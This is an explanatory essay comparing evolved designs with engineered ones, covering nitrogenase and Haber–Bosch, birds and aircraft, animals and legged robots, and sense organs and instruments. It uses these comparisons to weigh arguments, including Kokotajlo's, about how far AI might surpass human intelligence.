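Legumes such as soybeans and peas have nitrogen-fixing bacteria in nodules on their roots, where a protein similar to haemoglobin keeps free oxygen low. By common estimates, legumes use 3–7 grams of carbon for each gram of nitrogen fixed. The table converts this range to energy, with each gram of carbon per gram of nitrogen corresponding to about 545 kJ per mole of ammonia. *Regulation of Symbiotic Nitrogen Fixation in Legume Root Nodules* reports a wider range, from 1.4 to 12 grams. The lowest value is less than the enzyme alone should need, so it probably omits some of the carbon used. At the highest value, a legume would use 14 times as much energy per mole of ammonia as the best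 Haber–Bosch plant.

Industry took some time to become more energy-efficient than biology. According to the IEA, an electric-arc process developed in 1903 used about 400 gigajoules per tonne, more than any of these legumes. The first Haber–Bosch factories, ten years later, used about 100, close to the most efficient legumes in the table. By mid-century, factories needed about 60, slightly less than the enzyme on the 16-ATP count. Gains have slowed since 1990 as the best factories have approached the theoretical minimum.

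### Attempts to copy or move the enzyme

A cereal that fixed its own nitrogen would need much less fertiliser. Biologists have already transferred working nitrogenase genes into *Escherichia coli*, which doesn't normally fix nitrogen. Transferring them into crop plants is harder, partly because plants produce oxygen. Naghshbandi's *Engineering Nitrogenase for Planetary Sustainability* reviews efforts to put the enzyme into plant cells and to engineer bacteria that live alongside crops. Oxygen and the amount of energy the enzyme uses still limit both approaches.

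The enzyme is also difficult to build. Its central cluster contains seven iron atoms, nine sulphur atoms, a molybdenum atom and a carbon atom, attached to a small organic molecule. *Analysis of early intermediate states of the nitrogenase reaction* calls it the most complex metal cluster known in biology. A cell needs other proteins to assemble and deliver the cluster, and biochemists are still working out the steps. *Trafficking of a nitrogenase FeMo-cofactor assembly intermediate*, from March 2026, follows a half-built cluster as it moves between these proteins.

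Evolution has brought nitrogen fixation into complex cells at least once, by moving in a whole bacterium. In 2024 researchers reported that the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* has a nitrogen-fixing compartment, called the nitroplast. It descends from a bacterium that moved into the alga's ancestors around 100 million years ago. The nitroplast now divides in step with its host, from which it imports many of its proteins, and it has lost the part of photosynthesis that releases oxygen. This is good evidence that complex cells can accommodate nitrogenase, though a single-celled alga is very different from a maize plant.

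The energy needed to fix nitrogen does not necessarily rule out a self-fertilising cereal. Farmers apply an average of 98 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare to maize. Fixing each gram of nitrogen takes 3–7 grams of carbon, so fixing that much would use up 0.7–1.7 tonnes of plant matter per hectare. However, a crop that takes up nitrate from the soil also uses energy to turn it into ammonia. Großkopf and LaRoche estimate that this takes about as much carbohydrate as the nitrogenase reaction itself (2.17 units compared with 2.08). Most of the extra energy needed for fixation would then go into excluding oxygen and maintaining nodules, and engineers might be able to reduce that amount.

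Chemists are also trying to make ammonia at room temperature with electricity and artificial catalysts, but the electrons tend to combine with hydrogen ions to form hydrogen gas instead of reacting with nitrogen. Nitrogenase has the same problem to a lesser degree. At most 75% of its electrons reach nitrogen, and about 60% do in typical laboratory conditions, according to Cadoux, Ratcliff and colleagues (2023), in *Nitrogen Fixation and Hydrogen Evolution by Sterically Encumbered Mo-Nitrogenase*. Cardiff University (2024) put electrochemical synthesis at levels 1–4 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which means it had not left the laboratory.

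A third approach takes the natural enzyme out of the cell and supplies it with electrons from an electrode or a light-absorbing material. Applied Microbiology International (2026) describes one such project, which pairs enzymes with light-driven catalysts. Naghshbandi identifies the electrical connection to the enzyme and its stability as the main difficulties.

Engineers have not yet matched nitrogenase under the conditions it works in. As with redesigned rubisco, this is weak evidence about what is possible. Industry has also had less reason to try, because it can run reactions at 450 °C and a cell cannot. The most direct way to make ammonia without natural gas is to keep the Haber–Bosch reactor and get its hydrogen by splitting water. Until the 1960s, two Norwegian plants that did this with hydropower supplied a considerable share of the fertiliser sold in Europe.

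### Which design wins on which measure

| Measure | Better design | Gap (engineered ÷ evolved) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, enzyme alone | Industry | 2.3–3.4 |
| Energy use, whole legume | Industry | 3–8 |
| Output per hectare | Industry | about 100,000 |
| Speed per active site | Enzyme | about 0.05, very uncertain |
| Smallest working unit | Organism | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Building and copying itself | Organism | no ratio; factories can't |
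| Total nitrogen fixed per year | Unclear | 0.5–2 |

Output per hectare is the closest of these to peak performance. A large ammonia plant makes 2,000 tonnes of ammonia a day, or about 570,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year. A legume crop with five tonnes of shoots per hectare fixes roughly 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, so it would take more than five million hectares to match an ammonia plant that occupies perhaps 50 hectares. Much of this advantage comes from the gas piped into the plant, whereas the field collects its own energy from sunlight and also produces food.

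Each active site in nitrogenase converts about one nitrogen molecule per second into two molecules of ammonia. Cadoux and colleagues report that the slowest step is probably the release of phosphate after ATP splits, not the breaking of the nitrogen bond. The active sites on the iron catalyst used in Haber–Bosch plants are less well defined, so its rate is estimated here per exposed iron atom. If a plant that makes 2,000 tonnes of ammonia a day contains 300 tonnes of catalyst, with 50 micromoles of exposed iron per gram, each exposed atom makes about 0.1 molecules of ammonia per second. By this estimate, the enzyme is about 20 times as fast, at a temperature some 400 °C lower. But if only a few of the exposed atoms make most of the ammonia, the best iron sites may be as fast as the enzyme.

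Bacteria and Haber–Bosch plants make ammonia at very different scales. One *Crocosphaera* cell, about three thousandths of a millimetre across, fixes enough nitrogen in a night to make 0.2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of ammonia. A small hydropowered plant in Peru has a 25-megawatt water splitter, enough for around 60 tonnes of ammonia a day. Laboratory reactors can be much smaller, but commercial plants depend on size to keep costs down. They also run best without interruption. A cold start takes hours to days, according to Cardiff University, while the bacterium starts and stops fixing nitrogen every night.

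Neither design tolerates oxygen well. Compounds containing it, such as carbon monoxide, damage the iron catalyst, so plants remove them from the gas beforehand.

Estimates differ too much to say whether organisms or industry fix more nitrogen each year. The IEA attributes 63% of the total to organisms, more than half of that in the ocean, and 29% to fertiliser production. Threatt and Rees put the biological share at about half. *Investigating the Molybdenum Nitrogenase Mechanistic Cycle Using Spectroelectrochemistry* gives 32% for organisms and 65% for industry. The comparison is clearer on farms, where, by the IEA's figures, factories supply about twice as much newly fixed nitrogen as legumes and other nitrogen-fixing crops do.

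## Flying and running: animals and machines

Aircraft beat birds on speed and load by much larger factors than solar cells and ammonia plants beat their biological counterparts. On other measures, such as time in the air, animals are still well ahead.

### Flight records

| Measure | Animal | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest load | Bald eagle, 6.8 kg | An-225 cargo aircraft, 254 tonnes | 37,000 |
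| Speed in level flight | Common swift, 112 km/h | SR-71 jet, 3,530 km/h | 32 |
| Distance on the fuel carried at take-off | Bar-tailed godwit, 13,560 km | GlobalFlyer, 41,467 km | 3 |
| Time in the air | Common swift, 10 months | Zephyr solar drone, 67 days | 0.2 |
| Roll rate | Barn swallow, 5,000° per second | A-4 Skyhawk jet, 720° per second | 0.14 |
| Smallest size | Fairyfly wasp, 0.16 mm | Magnetically driven robot, 9 mm | 0.02 |

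In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as birds, which is conservative. A Boeing 747 freighter can lift about 20,000 times as much as the eagle, and the An-225 once lifted 37,000 times as much.

Their factor of ten for speed depends on which bird and aircraft we compare. Cargo aircraft cruise at 800–900 km/h, which is probably more than ten times as fast as an eagle carrying prey, but only seven or eight times as fast as a swift. The SR-71 was over 30 times as fast as a swift, but it carried little besides fuel and cameras. It was about nine times as fast as a diving peregrine falcon, though the falcon gets most of that speed from gravity.

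Most of the difference in load comes from size. The An-225 weighed about 285 tonnes empty, so it carried a little less than its own weight, while the eagle carried more than its own. But birds can't just grow larger to carry more. Hedenström (2010), in *Extreme Endurance Migration*, notes that the fuel load a bird can carry declines with body size, so birds heavier than about a kilogram can't make the longest flights. Aircraft avoid this limit because their engines produce far more power per kilogram than muscle does.

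Small size helps in manoeuvres because a short wing is easy to swing around. This explains much of the swallow's lead over the Skyhawk. Small quadcopters can roll at well over 1,000 degrees per second, so a comparison at equal size would be much closer.

Comparisons of flight endurance can quickly become outdated. When Hedenström wrote in 2010, the drone record was 82 hours, less than half the duration of the godwit's eight-day migration. In 2025, a later version of the same drone, the Zephyr, flew for 67 days. Swifts can still stay in the air much longer. The swift eats insects in flight and the Zephyr collects solar energy, so neither is limited by the energy it had stored at takeoff.

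### The energy cost of distance

Cost of transport is the energy that an animal or vehicle uses to move its own weight over a distance:

C = E ÷ (W × d)

E is the energy in joules, W the weight in newtons and d the distance in metres. The units cancel, so C is a pure number, and a lower value is better.

A five-month-old bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew 13,560 km non-stop from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days and one hour in October 2022, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. Nobody weighed this bird before it left, but Piersma and Gill (1998), in *Guts Don't Fly*, analysed nine young godwits that had hit a radar dome in Alaska, probably just after setting out across the Pacific. They weighed 367 grams on average, of which 201 grams was fat.

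The Boeing 787-9 that Qantas flew non-stop from London to Sydney in 2019 is a good match among aircraft. The figure for fuel burned comes from AirlineRatings' *Trip report*, the expected take-off weight from Australian Aviation's *Qantas completes second ultra long-haul research flight*, and the distance from CTV News. The calculation assumes 39 megajoules per kilogram of fat and 43 per kilogram of jet fuel. It uses the average weight during the flight because both fliers become much lighter on the way.

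| | Godwit | Boeing 787-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 201 g | 93,200 kg |
| Energy in the fuel | 7.8 × 10⁶ J | 4.0 × 10¹² J |
| Mass at take-off | 367 g | 233,000 kg |
| Average mass in flight | 266 g | 186,400 kg |
| Distance | 13,560 km | 17,800 km |
| Cost of transport | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The airliner was therefore 1.8 times as efficient as the godwit, while flying 18 times as fast.

The godwit's figure is the less certain of the two. The record bird may have carried more fat than the nine in the sample, or may have landed with some fat left. If the same fat load takes a godwit only 11,000 km, the usual distance from Alaska to New Zealand, the figure rises to 0.27.

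Godwits also get help from the wind. Gill, Tibbitts and colleagues (2008), in *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean*, tracked nine godwits by satellite and found that they left Alaska when the wind was blowing south. The wind averaged 8.3 metres per second early in the journey, about half the birds' average speed of 16.7 metres per second over the whole flight. For godwits leaving New Zealand, Battley and Piersma (2005), in *Body Composition and Flight Ranges of Bar-tailed Godwits*, predicted a range of 6,000 km without help from the wind and 8,600 km with it. If the wind extended the record flight by the same proportion, the godwit's cost of transport in still air would be about 0.32, and the gap would be 2.6.

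We can also work out where the airliner's advantage comes from. In steady flight, the cost of transport is 1 divided by the product of the lift-to-drag ratio and the share of fuel energy that muscles or engines turn into useful work. A long-range airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20 and engines that are about 40% efficient. That gives 1 ÷ (20 × 0.4) = 0.125, close to the figure from the Sydney flight.

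*Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) reports that muscle fibres are about 30% efficient in most animals. At that efficiency, the godwit would need a lift-to-drag ratio of 15 to reach a cost of transport of 0.22. At 23%, a common assumption for birds, it would need a ratio of 20, as high as the airliner's. That ratio seems too high for a small bird with flapping wings, which is another sign that the wind helped it along.

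Neither flier is at the limit of efficiency. The best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70. An aircraft with that ratio and 40% efficient engines would have a cost of transport of 0.036, meaning it would use about a sixth as much energy as the godwit to move the same weight the same distance. Adding engines and fuel would lower the ratio somewhat, though. Albatrosses already use much less of their own energy than godwits do, because they soar on the wind.

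The result also depends on what counts as cargo. The Qantas flight carried only about 50 people, weighing perhaps 5 tonnes with their luggage. Counting only that weight raises the airliner's cost of transport from 0.12 to about 4.6, while counting only the 166 grams of godwit left once its fat is gone raises the bird's to 0.36. A full airliner would be several times more efficient than this one, but it would still use more energy per kilogram delivered than the bird.

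The godwit achieves this partly by changing its body before the flight. Piersma, Gill and Ruthrauff (2021), in *Physiomorphic transformation in extreme endurance migrants*, compared the nine birds from the radar dome with seven that were still feeding. The two groups weighed about the same, but the departing birds were 55% fat and the feeding birds 17%. The departing birds also had much smaller livers, kidneys and intestines. A godwit apparently takes no more than about a month to shrink the organs it won't need in the air, and regrows them after it lands.

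An airliner has flown farther than the distance in the table. In July 2026 an Airbus A350-1000ULR flew 23,155 km from Melbourne to Toulouse in 24 hours and 24 minutes, with 13 people on board. Airways' *Airbus Says Qantas A350-1000ULR Sets Airliner Distance Record* points out that this was a test flight and that it doesn't show how far the aircraft could go with a full load of passengers.

### Fliers the size of insects

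Machines lose most of their advantages at the size of insects. Drag becomes larger relative to lift, and electric motors become weak and inefficient. Engineers often replace the motors with piezoelectric materials, which change shape under voltage. Burden and colleagues found that, per kilogram, muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much torque as the piezoelectric devices in small robots and about the same power.

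In January 2025, engineers at MIT described a 750-milligram robot that hovered for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That was roughly a hundred times as long as earlier robots of its size, but it drew its power through a wire. The globe skimmer, a dragonfly of about 300 milligrams, migrates across the Indian Ocean, and biologists estimate that it can fly for about 90 hours on its stored fat. The robot's flight time was therefore about 0.003 times the dragonfly's estimated flight time, even though the robot didn't carry its power supply.

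Robots that fly without a wire need to be larger or to get their power in some other way:

- A 259-milligram robot from Harvard flew under very bright lamps in 2019, for less than a second.
- A 4.2-gram solar-powered robot from Beihang University flew for an hour in sunlight in 2024. The ruby-throated hummingbird weighs about the same without its fat, and Hedenström lists a non-stop flight of 1,100 km for it, which takes about a day.
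- A 21-milligram robot from Berkeley, described in 2025, is the one in the table of flight records. It has no power source of its own and flies only inside a magnetic field that drives its rotor.

Agility has improved faster than endurance at this scale. By the end of 2025, the MIT group's robot had used a new controller to complete ten somersaults in 11 seconds.

Organisms grow from molecules upwards, so small parts are no harder for them to make than large ones. Engineers find large machines easier to build than small ones. AI systems don't have to be small, so the comparisons with large aircraft are more relevant to them.

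### Engine power and the first aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue about when AI will match people. He suspected that the main obstacle to powered flight had been engine power per kilogram, and that aeroplanes arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle. He began writing before he had data, then had an assistant collect figures for historical engines, mostly from before 1910. Power per kilogram had risen over time, reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time the first aeroplanes flew.

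Kokotajlo acknowledges problems with these data. His assistant couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. For most steam engines, the only available weight was that of the whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for muscle comes from a single species, though he says doubling or halving it would leave the graph looking much the same.

A powerful engine was not enough for flight. In 1903, the American astronomer Samuel Langley had an engine that produced about 400 watts per kilogram, compared with about 110 for the Wright brothers' engine. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

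Kokotajlo thinks insight and experiment determined who flew first, while engine power determined the decade in which it happened. Langley's failure fits this view, but it also fits the view that power and control were both serious obstacles that inventors happened to overcome at around the same time. One invention can't settle the matter, and Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence and wants a more thorough study of other technologies with an obvious counterpart in biology.

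The other half of his argument is about why evolved designs are so intricate. People often point to some feature of the brain that engineers can't reproduce, such as its ability to learn from little data, and conclude that powerful AI must be far away. Kokotajlo replies that evolution would have produced an intricate and efficient brain even if a simple neural network ten times as large, trained for ten times as long, could do the same work. He gives several reasons:

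- A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, and would make birth and movement harder.
- A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn, but also more chances to be eaten. Instincts are safer.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds clever refinements at no extra cost.
- Much of the brain's structure may serve to make the animal pursue survival and reproduction, and add little to its abilities.

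If these reasons are right, we should expect the brain to be intricate whether or not a cruder design would work as well, so its intricacy is almost no evidence either way. Anyone who bases an objection on some feature of the brain has to show that AI needs that feature and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it.

Kokotajlo wrote about when advanced AI will arrive, but the same reasoning applies to how far it could exceed human intelligence. If evolution produces intricate designs even when simpler ones would work, the brain's complexity and low energy use are not evidence of how close it is to the best possible mind.

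Flight also shows that knowing when machines matched animals tells us little about how far machines can surpass them. The Wrights' aircraft had an airspeed of about 50 km/h, slower than many birds. By 1976 the SR-71 had reached 3,530 km/h. Electric motors now produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle, according to Burden and colleagues.

Adding power kept improving aircraft because more power produces more speed and lift. The parallel with AI holds only if adding computing power keeps increasing intelligence in a similar way. Kokotajlo points to evidence that larger neural networks perform better, but we can't tell from the history of flight how far that trend will continue.

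Kokotajlo's example of aeroplanes, which he says worked without coming anywhere near the energy efficiency of birds, needs one update. For their weight, modern airliners need less energy to move than the godwit does. The first designs were crude and powerful, and decades of refinement then made them efficient as well.

### Better parts, worse runners

Aircraft differ from birds in having fixed wings and separate engines. Legged robots copy animals more closely, so they are easier to compare with animals part by part. Burden and colleagues compared the two on power supply, frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensing and control. Their comparison covers parts already used in running robots and excludes things like spider silk and nuclear reactors.

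| Property | Biological part | Engineered part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered per kg of fuel | Fat | Petrol engine | below 0.5 |
| Energy delivered per kg of fuel | Fat | Battery | 0.02 |
| Speed of refuelling | Digestion | Fuel tank | about 10 |
| Stiffness for its density | Bone | Carbon fibre | 3–5 |
| Strength for its density | Bone | Carbon fibre | about 10 |
| Peak torque per kg | Muscle | Motor without gears | 0.2–0.5 |
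| Power per kg | Muscle | Electric motor | 10 or more |
| Energy efficiency | Muscle | Electric motor | about 3 |
| Speed of signals | Nerve | Ethernet cable | at least 1,000 |

Suitable gears can remove muscle's advantage in torque. Eyes and cameras are about equally sensitive, since both can detect single photons. Strain gauges can detect far smaller deformations than biological sensors. But animals have many more sensors than machines. A person has about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors. Brains also have far more neurons than the artificial spiking networks in the comparison, although some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

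Burden and colleagues found that animals run with greater range, agility and robustness than robots, even though comparing only their parts would suggest that robots should run about as well or better. Robots were slower than animals of similar size, and fell further behind on rough or soft ground. Some insects run well after losing a leg, and a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, while similar damage or loading cripples a robot.

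The best result for robots was in energy use. A walking robot called Ranger covered 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. For its weight, it used half as much energy per kilometer as a human walker. But it needed a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it.

Burden and colleagues conclude that animals run better than machines mainly because their parts work better together. They argue this partly by elimination and partly through a thought experiment about a runner made from the best parts of animals and machines, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles and fast electronic signals. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run as well as an animal. They suspect the same of simulated robots with unbreakable frames and ideal motors. Nobody had run that simulation, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

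Integration is hard for several reasons. Engineers have no agreed measures of agility or robustness to optimise. Improving one part can make another work worse, and the effects often appear only once the whole machine is running. Engineers also can't try every possible combination, because there are far too many. Animals have gone through 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations as robots, so evolution has had much longer to search.

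Comparing brains and computers part by part can be misleading. A transistor can switch much faster than a neuron fires, but better parts don't necessarily make a machine more capable. A machine can also outperform an animal despite having some worse parts. The robot Ranger walked more efficiently than a person, even though batteries store far less energy per kilogram than fat.

The comparison is also limited to legs. Engineers who want speed on land use wheels, and an ordinary car on a road is faster than a cheetah. Roboticists study legs because they are useful where there are no roads.

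Running robots have improved considerably since 2024. In November 2024, a four-legged robot from the South Korean university KAIST completed a marathon on a single charge in about 4 hours and 20 minutes. The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record.

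Motors and batteries can't have improved that much in a year, so most of the gain presumably came from better design and control, including practice in simulation. Burden and colleagues expected progress in these areas. But people are slow sprinters compared with many animals. The fastest legged robots of 2025 ran at about 10 metres per second, roughly a third of a cheetah's top speed. The Beijing races also took place on prepared roads, so they didn't test robots on the rough ground where animals had the largest lead.

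## Sensing light, sound, chemicals and magnetic fields

Evolved senses tend to be closer to their physical limits than leaves, wings or legs are, but even when a sense has little room for improvement, a machine can do the same job far better. In the dark, the human eye registers about 30% of the photons that reach it, so no detector could register much more than three times as many. Yet the Hubble telescope has photographed galaxies billions of times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye.

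### Light

Photons arrive at random, so even steady light fluctuates. If a source delivers N photons on average in a given time, the actual number typically varies by about √N, which is 10% for 100 photons and 1% for 10,000. This photon noise is a property of the light, so no detector can remove it, and missed photons or false signals make the measurement less precise.

The rod cells people use in dim light respond to single photons, but it is less clear whether a person can notice one. Experiments in the 1940s found that people could report flashes of about five to seven photons. But ordinary light sources emit a varying number of photons, so nobody knew exactly how many had arrived in any one flash.

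Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, got around this with a crystal that occasionally splits an ultraviolet photon into two lower-energy photons. One went to a camera and the other towards a participant's eye, so the camera showed which trials involved a single photon. Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for about 40 minutes before each session. In every trial they heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, only one of which could coincide with a photon. They said which sound they thought had coincided with the photon and how confident they were.

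The camera registered exactly one photon in 2,420 of 30,767 trials. In those trials the participants were right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.0545). In the 242 trials where they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001).

Even a perfect observer would have done only slightly better overall. About 20% of the photons reached the eye, and the eye registers about 30% of those, so only about 6% of the trials produced a signal in the retina. Someone who got all of those trials right and guessed on the rest would be correct 53% of the time (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5).

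Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, doubt that people can see single photons. They recorded from nerve cells in primate retinas and tested five people. Their results suggest that in the dimmest light, human vision relies on a pathway that needs at least two photon responses to coincide in a pool of roughly 2,000 rods. This filter removes noise, but also many genuine single-photon signals. They report that when they ran a near-identical version of the 2016 experiment with more trials, people did no better than chance. They had not yet published this result in full, but together with the weak overall result in 2016, it leaves single-photon vision unproven.

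The same study provides better evidence that the eye works close to a physical limit. When the five people judged which of two dim flashes was brighter, their average performance was close to the limit set by photon noise. The retina seems to discard signals from lone photons to compare brightness well.

*Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015), by the physicist William Bialek, describes flies' light-sensing cells as nearly ideal photon counters at up to about 100,000 photons per second. Flies' motion-sensitive neurons estimate movement to within a factor of two of the limit set by the noise in the fly's cells and the blur from its tiny lenses, so a larger eye could do better.

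The most efficient artificial light detectors use a superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance. A photon heats a small section of the wire, which briefly regains its resistance and produces an electrical pulse. *Detecting single infrared photons toward optimal system detection efficiency* (2020) reports a detector that registers 98% of photons when cooled to 0.8 °C above absolute zero, and 95% at 2.1 °C above. Chang, Los and colleagues measured 94–99.5%, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points, in *Detecting Infrared Single Photons with Near-Unity System Detection Efficiency* (2020). Coolers that reach such temperatures typically draw a kilowatt or more.

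These records are for infrared light, which people can't see. *Photonic quantum information with time-bins* (2025) notes that detectors designed for the infrared light used in telecommunications are usually less efficient in visible light. Good silicon detectors reach about 90% efficiency and need much less cooling.

| Measure | Human eye | Superconducting detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photons registered | about 30% | 98% | 3 |
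| False signals per cm² per second | about 50,000 | below 0.00625 | about 8 million |
| Time resolution in dim light | about 0.2 seconds | a few picoseconds | over 10¹⁰ |
| Number of light-sensing elements | about 100 million | 400,000 | 0.004 |

The eye has an efficiency of 0.3, so a perfect detector would be about 3.3 times as efficient. It would judge brightness only 1.8 times as precisely, because photon noise makes precision grow with the square root of the number of photons detected.

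There is far more room to reduce false signals. Heat alone triggers a monkey's rod about once every 160 seconds, so 100 million such rods would produce some 600,000 false signals a second. The superconducting figure, from *Particle Physics Driven by Quantum Technology* (2026), depends on extreme cold, which no warm-blooded animal could copy.

Large arrays are harder to build than single detectors. *High-efficiency, high-count-rate 2D superconducting nanowire single-photon detector array* (Fleming, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2025) reports 65% efficiency across a complete 64-pixel system and identifies the heat that readout cables carry into the cooler as the main obstacle to larger arrays. A research camera from 2023 has 400,000 pixels, far fewer than the number of rods in the eye.

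### Sound

Air molecules striking the eardrum at random create a faint background noise. By a standard formula, this noise is about 4 micropascals (millionths of a pascal, the unit of pressure) between 1,000 and 6,000 hertz. A young adult with good hearing can detect a tone of about 10 micropascals at around 3,500 hertz. Such a tone moves the air by about a trillionth of a metre, a hundredth of the width of an atom.

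The ear also filters out most of the noise at other frequencies. In the roughly 400-hertz-wide band that it uses to pick out this tone, the air's noise is only about 1 micropascal, so human hearing could detect pressures about ten times smaller before reaching that limit. Cats are closer to the limit. They can hear about 6 micropascals at 8,000 hertz, where the air's noise in a band of similar relative width is about 3 micropascals.

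The quietest laboratory microphones have a noise level of about 15 micropascals over the whole audible range, or perhaps 3 in the ear's narrow band. This makes them more sensitive than human ears by a small factor. Phone microphones are some 20 to 40 times noisier than the laboratory ones.

Gravitational-wave detectors measure much smaller movements than the ear can. The first wave that the LIGO observatory detected, in 2015, had a frequency within the range of human hearing. It changed the length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/300,000 of the movement of air in the faintest audible tone. LIGO could not replace an ear for hearing nearby animals. It achieves its sensitivity with lasers and heavy mirrors hung in a vacuum, where there is almost no air to jostle them.

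### Chemicals

In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how precisely a cell can measure the concentration of a chemical around it. Mugler and Rose (2026), in *Cell sensing*, give the result in simplified form:

δc/c ≈ 1 ÷ √(caDt)

The left side is the fractional error. On the right, c is the concentration in molecules per unit volume, a is the cell's size, D measures how fast the molecules diffuse, and t is the measurement time.

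The formula comes from counting molecules. A region the size of the cell contains about ca³ molecules, and diffusion replaces them with a fresh sample every a²/D seconds, so the cell gets about tD/a² independent samples in time t. That is caDt molecules in total, and the fractional error of a random count is 1 divided by the square root of the count.

For example, small molecules diffuse at about 1,000 square micrometres per second, and a one-micromolar solution contains about 600 of them per cubic micrometre. A cell one micrometre across could therefore count about 600,000 molecules in a second, with an error of 0.13%. At a thousandth of that concentration, the error would be 4%. Measuring for four times as long would halve the error.

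Berg and Purcell used their theory to predict that a bacterium must swim for at least a second to tell whether the concentration of food is rising or falling. Bacteria do swim for about a second before changing direction, so Berg and Purcell concluded that bacterial senses were close to the physical limit. In *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, Bialek and Setayeshgar later extended the theory to processes inside the cell and argued that these approach their limits too.

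Direct measurements have since contradicted the conclusion about bacteria. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports that individual *Escherichia coli* cells encode about a hundredth as much useful information about the concentrations they swim through as physics allows, because their own signalling is noisy. According to Mugler and Rose, a bacterium seems to need many turns to find the right direction. It still drifts towards food, but more slowly.

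The original conclusion relied on a bacterium's swimming time of about a second matching the time it needs to measure its surroundings, but it might swim that long for other reasons. Similar reasoning suggests that amoebae sense chemical gradients near the limit, since they would need at least three seconds of measurement and take about that long to respond. Mugler and Rose leave open whether cells like these are also far from the limit.

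Temperature sensing in bacteria is even further from the physical limit. In theory, a cell could measure the temperature of the surrounding water to one part in a million in less than a microsecond, but some bacteria that sense temperature with pairs of proteins have errors of around 10%.

Some animals can smell airborne chemicals at extremely low concentrations. Trained dogs have detected amyl acetate, which smells of bananas, at one or two parts per trillion. Male silkworm moths respond to about 1,000 molecules of the female's scent per cubic centimetre of air, or one molecule in 25 quadrillion. A single molecule can make one of the moth's receptor cells fire, so the cells have almost no room to become more sensitive.

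Mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass, can detect many vapours at around one part per trillion and a few at parts per quadrillion. The moth is therefore roughly 25 to 25,000 times more sensitive, but only to its own species' scent. Electronic noses, which combine several cheap gas sensors, usually need concentrations of parts per billion or more. Dogs also recognise complex mixtures and follow them to their source, which a mass spectrometer can't do by itself.

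### Magnetic fields

Robins and other migratory birds use the Earth's magnetic field as a compass. A light-sensitive protein in the eye is the leading candidate for the sensor, but biologists haven't settled how the sensor works. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla (billionths of a tesla). Some experiments suggest that pigeons notice changes of a few tens of nanotesla, though the evidence is disputed.

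Physicists often judge magnetometers by this benchmark:

B²Vt ÷ 2μ₀ ≈ ħ

B is the smallest detectable field, V is the sensor's volume, t is the measuring time, and μ₀ and ħ are physical constants. A sensor of one cubic millimetre that measures for one second could detect a field of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ tesla. The formula is not a strict law, and some designs might detect smaller fields.

The best quantum magnetometers, which use superconducting loops or a vapour of atoms, can detect about 10⁻¹⁵ tesla with one second of measurement. If a pigeon can detect 50 nanotesla, these magnetometers are about 50 million times more sensitive, the largest gap in this section between an animal sense and an instrument for measuring the same quantity. However, the most sensitive instruments need shielding from the Earth's field, which the bird has to work in.

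### Component headroom and task headroom

**Component headroom** is how much better a part could make the same measurement under the same conditions. **Task headroom** is how much better anything could do the part's job. Task headroom can be enormous even when component headroom is close to 1.

Hubble's mirror collects about 100,000 times as much light as a fully open pupil. Its deepest image took about two million seconds, ten million times the eye's exposure time in the dark. Together these would make Hubble 10¹² times as sensitive as the eye, and better detector efficiency could increase that by only a factor of three. In practice the gain is nearer 10¹⁰, because the sky itself glows faintly.

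Instruments can also use signals that no animal senses. The Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes on several continents, resolves details over two million times finer than the eye can. X-rays show broken bones that no improvement in vision would reveal. A satellite receiver gives a traveller's position to within a few metres, which even a perfect magnetic compass could not do.

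Organisms can also detect weaker signals than their individual parts can. The heat-sensing organs of some snakes contain molecular channels that respond to changes of about 1 °C, yet the attached neurons respond to changes a thousandth that size. Mugler and Rose say the neurons probably do this by combining input from many channels. They also describe groups of cells that follow chemical gradients too shallow for any one cell to detect.

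The argument about AI is about how well a task can be done, and an artificial mind doesn't have to do it with better neurons. A sense organ close to its limit is therefore evidence against the claim that evolution's parts are poor, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a different system could do the same job.

### Cameras and the eye

Christiano's survey estimates that cameras are about three orders of magnitude worse than the eye. It draws on *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye* (Skorka and Joseph, 2011), which compared the eye with 24 image sensors. The most balanced sensor, from 2003, used about ten times as much power as the eye and had a tenth of the eye's temporal resolution and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying the three shortfalls gives four orders of magnitude, but Christiano thought this was too generous to the eye and lowered the estimate to about three.

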